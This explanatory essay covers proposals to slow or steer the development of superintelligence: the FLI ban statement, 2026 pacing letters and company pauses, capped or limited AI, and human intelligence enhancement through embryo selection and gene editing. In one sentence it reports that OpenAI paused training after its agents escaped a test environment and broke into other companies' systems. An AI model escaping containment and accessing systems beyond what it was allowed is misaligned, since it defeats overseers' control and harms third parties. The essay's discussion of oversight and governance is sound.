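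On these numbers, competition makes the race unavoidable only if leaders think the danger is small or can't check on their rivals. Inspections and better evidence of danger would both help avoid it. Beliefs about inevitability also matter, because a country that is sure its rival will continue should continue as well. Fisher and Severini argue that faith in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Vinge later sounded less certain. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe.

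### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the most demanding of the well-known proposals. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it.

The institute, a nonprofit, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) also names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement has drawn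 more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

Neither the United States nor China has adopted the ban. Supporters can cite a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. But the institute campaigns for the ban, and voters can want oversight without wanting a prohibition.

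The ban has no end date. If scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, people would stay in control indefinitely. If scientists did agree and the public approved, people would again have to choose between watching a superintelligence and joining it, though experts would consider this one controllable.

### From a petition to a slower pace

Employees of the AI companies have asked for less. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By September the letter had 1,386 signatures. One signatory warned that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

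OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was sympathetic. He told reporters that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. The American think tank IFP turned the request into policy recommendations. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws wanted the companies to act sooner. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

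On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
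3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models show dangerous behaviour, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to improve day-to-day security and monitoring, work on models' aims, research what happens inside them, and develop harder tests.

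American law may hinder the second step. Antitrust rules exist to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these rules might prevent a joint pause. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in a second essay, on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and powers to pace the most capable models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the speed limit as a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, meant to keep a model from immediately building its successor without people. Anthropic is already trying a version in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained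 model for research on the next model's capabilities.

A wait like this would have little effect while progress is slow and a large effect once it is fast. In the earlier example, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last, and a thousandfold gain takes 40 months. If each doubling needed a new model, and each new model could not be used to develop the next for three months, the same gain would take 70 months. The last five doublings would take 21 months instead of six, giving people more time when they would otherwise have the least. Companies could weaken the rule by making each new model a bigger improvement over the last, so regulators would also have to limit the size of each improvement.

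### The pauses of 2026 as a test of Vinge's argument

Companies did give up some of their advantage in 2026. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff from capability research to safety. Amodei stressed that no safety incident had caused the delay.

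These pauses were short and partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the lost time, although Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay, and its new shareholders presumably expect it to keep building better models. Not all of the pauses show that a company will act against its own interests. Any company might stop using a product that broke into other companies' systems, and Altman said that OpenAI paused training in the summer after its agents escaped a test environment and did so.

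Checking on competitors remains hard. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment caused a similar difficulty.

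The US government has behaved inconsistently. In September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as Vinge would have predicted. Yet Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found long-hidden security flaws in widely used software, had pushed his administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. That role gives the government some of the power it would need to impose a general slowdown, even if it doesn't want one. The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

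China is the usual reason for not going further. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want one under a treaty that China would also sign. thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, suggest that he would not. If so, no amount of progress on verification would persuade him to stop altogether, and the underlying disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

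Vinge was wrong if he meant that competitors never slow down. He may still be right that they will not stop, because in 2026 nobody delayed for more than a few weeks or renounced the goal of building superintelligence.

### Capable AI that stays under human direction

Some people would rather limit the kind of AI people build than the pace of development. The idea goes back at least to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and examine their output before using it. Vinge objected that confined machines would lose out to unrestricted ones.

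Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a modern version in his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wants systems that far exceed people at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or designing batteries, but that have limited autonomy and always serve people. Microsoft set up a team to build them. If hospitals mainly want correct diagnoses, a machine that can only diagnose is nearly as useful to them as one that can also run a company. The restriction matters much more in fields such as AI research or war, where a machine that acts without waiting for people has a large advantage.

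In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes forbidding AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, but not all three. He would enforce the limit mainly through hardware, with a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second on running one. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cap on running a model allows about 100,000 such chips. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties.

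OpenAI proposes capping how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if they could not understand it. The cap could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. But language models already predict text much better than people do, so perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds people in other ways. OpenAI would combine it with other tests and base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model.

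### Using the delay to make people more intelligent

If the cap can rise with human ability, raising human ability is a way to get more from AI without giving up control. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have a more urgent reason for enhancing people. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. They believe that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a sound plan for controlling a superintelligence from an unsound one, and that the first serious mistake could leave no chance to try again. Much more capable researchers might recognise a bad plan before anyone acted on it.

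In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) imagines people using limited AI to redesign their own genes, becoming more intelligent, and then improving both their genes and the tools. People would drive the intelligence explosion instead of watching it. Yet he expects enhancement through successive generations of children to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He puts more hope in people editing the genes in their own bodies, which would bring gains without waiting for a child to grow up.

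### Choosing among ten embryos

Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement closest to ordinary medicine. Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for about five days. They take a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA. Software adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose the one with the highest score.

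The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

i × σ × √(R²/2).

Here i is how far the best of a group usually stands above the group's average, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 for a group of ten. σ is the standard deviation of IQ, 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves it because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families. If the score explains 10 percent,

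1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2) ≈ 5 IQ points.

Ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average. Having more embryos helps surprisingly little, since choosing the best of 100 would gain only about 8 points. Doubling R² to 20 percent would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7. The real gain could also be lower than 5, because many embryos do not lead to a birth. If each transfer had a 50 percent chance of success and the parents tried the embryos in order, starting with the highest-scoring one, the expected gain would be a little under 4.

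Current scores are roughly good enough for the example. Okbay and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment*, used data from about three million people to build a score that explained 12 to 16 percent of the variation in years of schooling. That figure overstates how much the score would help parents choose an embryo. People with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who also give them a more favourable home, whereas the embryos would all grow up in the same home. Among siblings, the score predicts schooling only about half as well, although scores for IQ seem to lose less accuracy. Researchers also built these scores mostly from data on people of European descent, and they are less accurate for everyone else.

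Some companies already sell rankings of embryos by predicted IQ. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering this service and claimed a gain of more than six points. For selection among ten embryos to produce a six-point gain, the genetic score would have to explain about 13.5 percent of the variation in IQ between people and predict differences between siblings equally well.

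A small rise in average IQ has a proportionally larger effect on the number of people with very high IQs. In a group of 100,000 children, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If every child gained 5 points, about 380 would. The increase might be useful to a small research field, though few of these children would choose to study AI safety. It would also require 100,000 families willing to go through fertility treatment, and the children would need about 20 years to grow up and several more to train.

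Schooling may raise intelligence as much, and sooner, because a government could start now with people who are already alive. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The gains may not keep adding up with more years of schooling, and they may reflect test skills more than general ability.

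### Editing genes, and the objections

Nobody expects a gain of 5 IQ points to prepare people for a superintelligence. Larger gains would require editing genes directly or selecting embryos repeatedly, perhaps over several generations in a laboratory. Producing those generations would require eggs grown from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice from such eggs, but growing human eggs this way remains experimental.

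If each edit to an embryo's DNA added 0.2 IQ points, 100 edits would add 20. But a polygenic score mostly identifies stretches of DNA associated with higher IQ, and the variant that causes the difference may lie nearby. If half the edits hit the wrong variant, half the gain would be lost. The risk of harm would also grow with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, an embryo with 100 edits would have only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it.

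Even correct edits can have harmful side effects. Pearce describes mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. They learned better but seem to have felt more pain. He adds that trials of genetic enhancement in people would take decades, and would be hard to control because everyone except identical twins has a different genome.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. No race followed, even though the technique was widely available, which suggests that condemnation and law can hold back a technology that offers little immediate advantage. Vinge could still point out that somebody broke the rules, and superintelligence would be much harder to hold back because its early stages already make money.

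One ethical objection is that the child cannot consent to the risk, and might inherit a mistake and pass it on. Selecting children for intelligence also recalls the eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Even if parents made the choice instead of governments, they could come under pressure if everyone else's children had the advantage, and the rich would get it first. Another objection is that a child born to help solve a research problem may reasonably want to do something else.

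Pearce thinks that leaving human nature alone is more dangerous than changing it. People killed more than 100 million other people in the twentieth century, and he fears what they will do with stronger weapons. That is an argument for making people kinder, which selecting for IQ would not necessarily do, because more intelligent people with the same rivalries might just race more effectively.

### How long a delay would have to last

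The table compares rough estimates of when each kind of enhancement could first help people understand or control AI, assuming work starts now and researchers get only modest help from machines.

| Enhancement | Possible gain | Years before it could help |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year | 2 to 10 |
| Brain–computer interface | faster communication, perhaps little better reasoning | more than 10 |
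| Brain emulation | copies that could run faster than people | more than 20 |
| Choosing among ten embryos | about 5 IQ points | about 25 |
| Editing embryos | tens of points, if it works | 40 or more |

AI might find the relevant genes much faster, but it cannot make a child reach 25 sooner. An editing method that worked on adults would avoid this wait, though many genes that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, and a treatment would have to reach billions of neurons. Relying on embryos therefore requires a delay at least ten times as long as the year or two Amodei hopes for, and about 200 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks.

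A long delay is more likely to break down than a short one. If an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting two years but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, it would have a 78 percent chance of lasting 25 years. A treaty meant to outlast a generation would have to be several times as reliable as one meant to give researchers time for better tests.

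Better software would also weaken any fixed limit on hardware. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a result that now takes Aguirre's 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²² after ten years, few enough for a single H100 to complete in about 200 days. Progress would probably slow if companies could run fewer large experiments, but to make a ban last, regulators would still have to tighten its limits repeatedly and perhaps restrict research as well. Research would be harder to police, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre far more easily than they can find a dangerous algorithm on a laptop.

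### Whether steering can last

Even a short delay that only postpones the decision is useful, because researchers may learn whether they can control stronger models, and people would then choose with better evidence. If that evidence were discouraging, they could extend the delay. But if companies use the delay only to prepare the next model, little changes except when the decision is made, which is why Amodei insists on how the time should be used.

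Using the delay for embryo selection is much less promising. The children would still be growing up when any slowdown that a major company or government has proposed came to an end, and 5 extra IQ points would hardly help them keep up with a machine that doubled in capability every year. The plan makes sense only for someone who expects a ban to last for decades, and a world able to enforce such a ban would already have solved much of the problem of competition.

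Limited AI has a better chance of lasting because people would give up less. If specialised systems cured diseases and designed cheap batteries, fewer people would feel they were missing something by refusing a machine that could do everything. Someone would still gain by breaking the rules, especially in war, so inspectors and courts would have to enforce them for as long as people wanted to stay in charge.

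Even if people firmly controlled the machines, Ruth the nurse could have no more influence over them than if she were only watching. In 2026 a few executives and officials decided when to pause, and nearly everyone else learned of it from the news. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would give people like Ruth a say by making strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, though it does not specify how to measure that support.
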